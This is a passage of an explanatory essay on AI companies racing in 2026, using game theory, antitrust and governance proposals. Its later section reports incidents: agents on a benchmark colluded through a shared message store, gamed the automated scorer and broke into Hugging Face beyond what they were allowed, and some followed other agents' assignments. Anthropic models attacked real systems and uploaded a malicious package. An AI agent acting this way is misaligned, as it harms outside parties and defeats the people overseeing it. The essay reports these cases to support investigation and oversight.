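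Inspections can keep both companies from racing once they have slowed down, but they don't get them to slow down in the first place. If both are already racing, each still does worse by slowing down first, so each needs some trust in the other. Faster inspections reduce the trust needed. If a company that slows down would learn of cheating in time to start racing again, it should slow down whenever it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. If it would learn too late, and a fine reduces the cheat's gain to 2.5 but leaves the honest company with 1, that chance must be more than two in three.

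Trust is harder to achieve with more companies. Suppose a company has four rivals and thinks each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word. If they decide independently, the chance that all four keep their word is about 66 per cent.

The result also depends on how dangerous the companies think racing is. Racing alone is worth 4 only if the winner survives. A company that thought racing had a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that left it with nothing would value racing alone at 2.8, and would keep to an agreement even without inspections. Better evidence of danger could therefore make restraint more likely. But all the companies have to hold back, so the agreement would depend on the least worried company.

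### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026. In November, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, cited that decision when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). They accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

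The game predicts this, because a company that pauses alone gets the worst result in the table. But a company that simply wanted more revenue would have done the same, so the decision doesn't prove that competition forced Anthropic to make it. Anthropic also held back Mythos Preview in April without waiting for its rivals to do the same, so a company that is ahead can evidently show some restraint, at least for one model and for a few months.

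The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested judging models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

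Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days later. In the same article that discussed pretraining loss, he published the company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. If a company can make its models more capable without improving their perplexity score, the inspectors in the game would be measuring the wrong thing, and the company could race while appearing to slow down.

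The exchange is better evidence of control than the dropped commitments are. Each company told its main rival that it was interested in restraint, and Anthropic released data that makes comparison easier. But a company can talk about restraint without giving up much. It would be stronger evidence if a company accepted a limit that delayed one of its own models.

American competition law makes such an agreement harder. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing down (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait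 for one. Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Antitrust law exists for good reasons, since companies that agree to hold back a product usually do so to raise prices. But it can also punish the cooperation that would get two companies out of a race. Governments wrote that law and could change it, so people have more control than the companies' own choices suggest. A government could also impose the same limit on every company in the country, so none would lose ground to a domestic rival by obeying it.

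Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives. Building the institutions for that requires enough stability between competing powers. Human control and this stability depend on each other, so a country probably can't secure human control for its own people while it is in an all-out race with its rivals.

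### When AI goes beyond its instructions

So far, people have usually supplied the aims. The Stuxnet computer worm, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, was sophisticated, but people chose its target and spent years planning the attack. In 2026, however, several AI agents attacked targets that nobody had chosen for them.

In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises reconstructing what had happened (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent each other.

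The instructions clearly limited agents to the specified flaw. But according to the benchmark's creators, that is impossible for about 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly hoping to find out how OpenAI scored the test. The agents often recognised that this was out of bounds. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

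They didn't need to attack anyone to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but wrongly thought OpenAI would check how they got them.

Toyama describes technology as a tool that multiplies people's capacity "in the direction of human intent". The agents at OpenAI only partly fit that description. People had given them the aim of passing the test, but nobody had asked them to attack another company. Some of their instructions came from other agents. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, an AI classifier labeled 25 as acting partly on another agent's assignment and 21 as acting partly to help the group. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check those counts in detail.

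People could still stop the break-in, so it wasn't a full loss of control. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They put most of their effort into fooling an automated scorer.

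OpenAI's staff had also had a chance to prevent it. On 4 July, heavy use by agents crashed the internal software store through which they later exchanged messages. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, repaired a flaw that had let agents take over the store, and replaced the store with a fresh copy. The repair left open the route that the agents used next. OpenAI approved new tests on 7 July, and by the next day the new agents were leaving each other messages.

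The break-in is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Customers, insurers and courts had no chance to step in, and Hugging Face was not taking part in the test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving thousands of agents a route to the internet is a form of deployment. If so, AI companies make some of the most important deployment decisions internally, where outsiders have the least influence.

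The agents were also probably less likely to refuse than people would have been. More than 90 per cent of those already using the message board joined the attack, though the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, describes one agent that declined because it judged the attack malicious. If a criminal plot needed 700 people, several would probably refuse.

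In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reviewed four cases in which its models broke into outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but human error in the setup had connected them to the internet, where they could reach real targets. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

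These models were doing roughly what people had asked, believing that nothing around them was real. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases. Anthropic had an interest in judging its own products mildly, but it found their behaviour reckless.

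AI can amplify mistakes as well as intentions. Suppose one task in a thousand accidentally harms an outsider. A person who completes ten tasks a year would cause an accident about once a century. If AI agents let the same person complete 10,000 tasks a year, there would be about ten accidents a year, even if the agents were no more careless than the person.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations.

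AI agents are already difficult to investigate. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but couldn't rule it out. People can't correct what AI agents are doing if they can't find out what the agents are doing, and this problem will get worse if the number of agents grows faster than reliable ways of checking them develop.

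OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigators could examine, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader on LessWrong still objected to these terms, and wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The reader suggested that if companies wouldn't agree to this voluntarily, the law should require it after any sufficiently serious incident. Such a law would help inspectors catch a company that broke an agreement to slow down. Because it would apply to every company in the country, none would fall behind its domestic rivals by complying.
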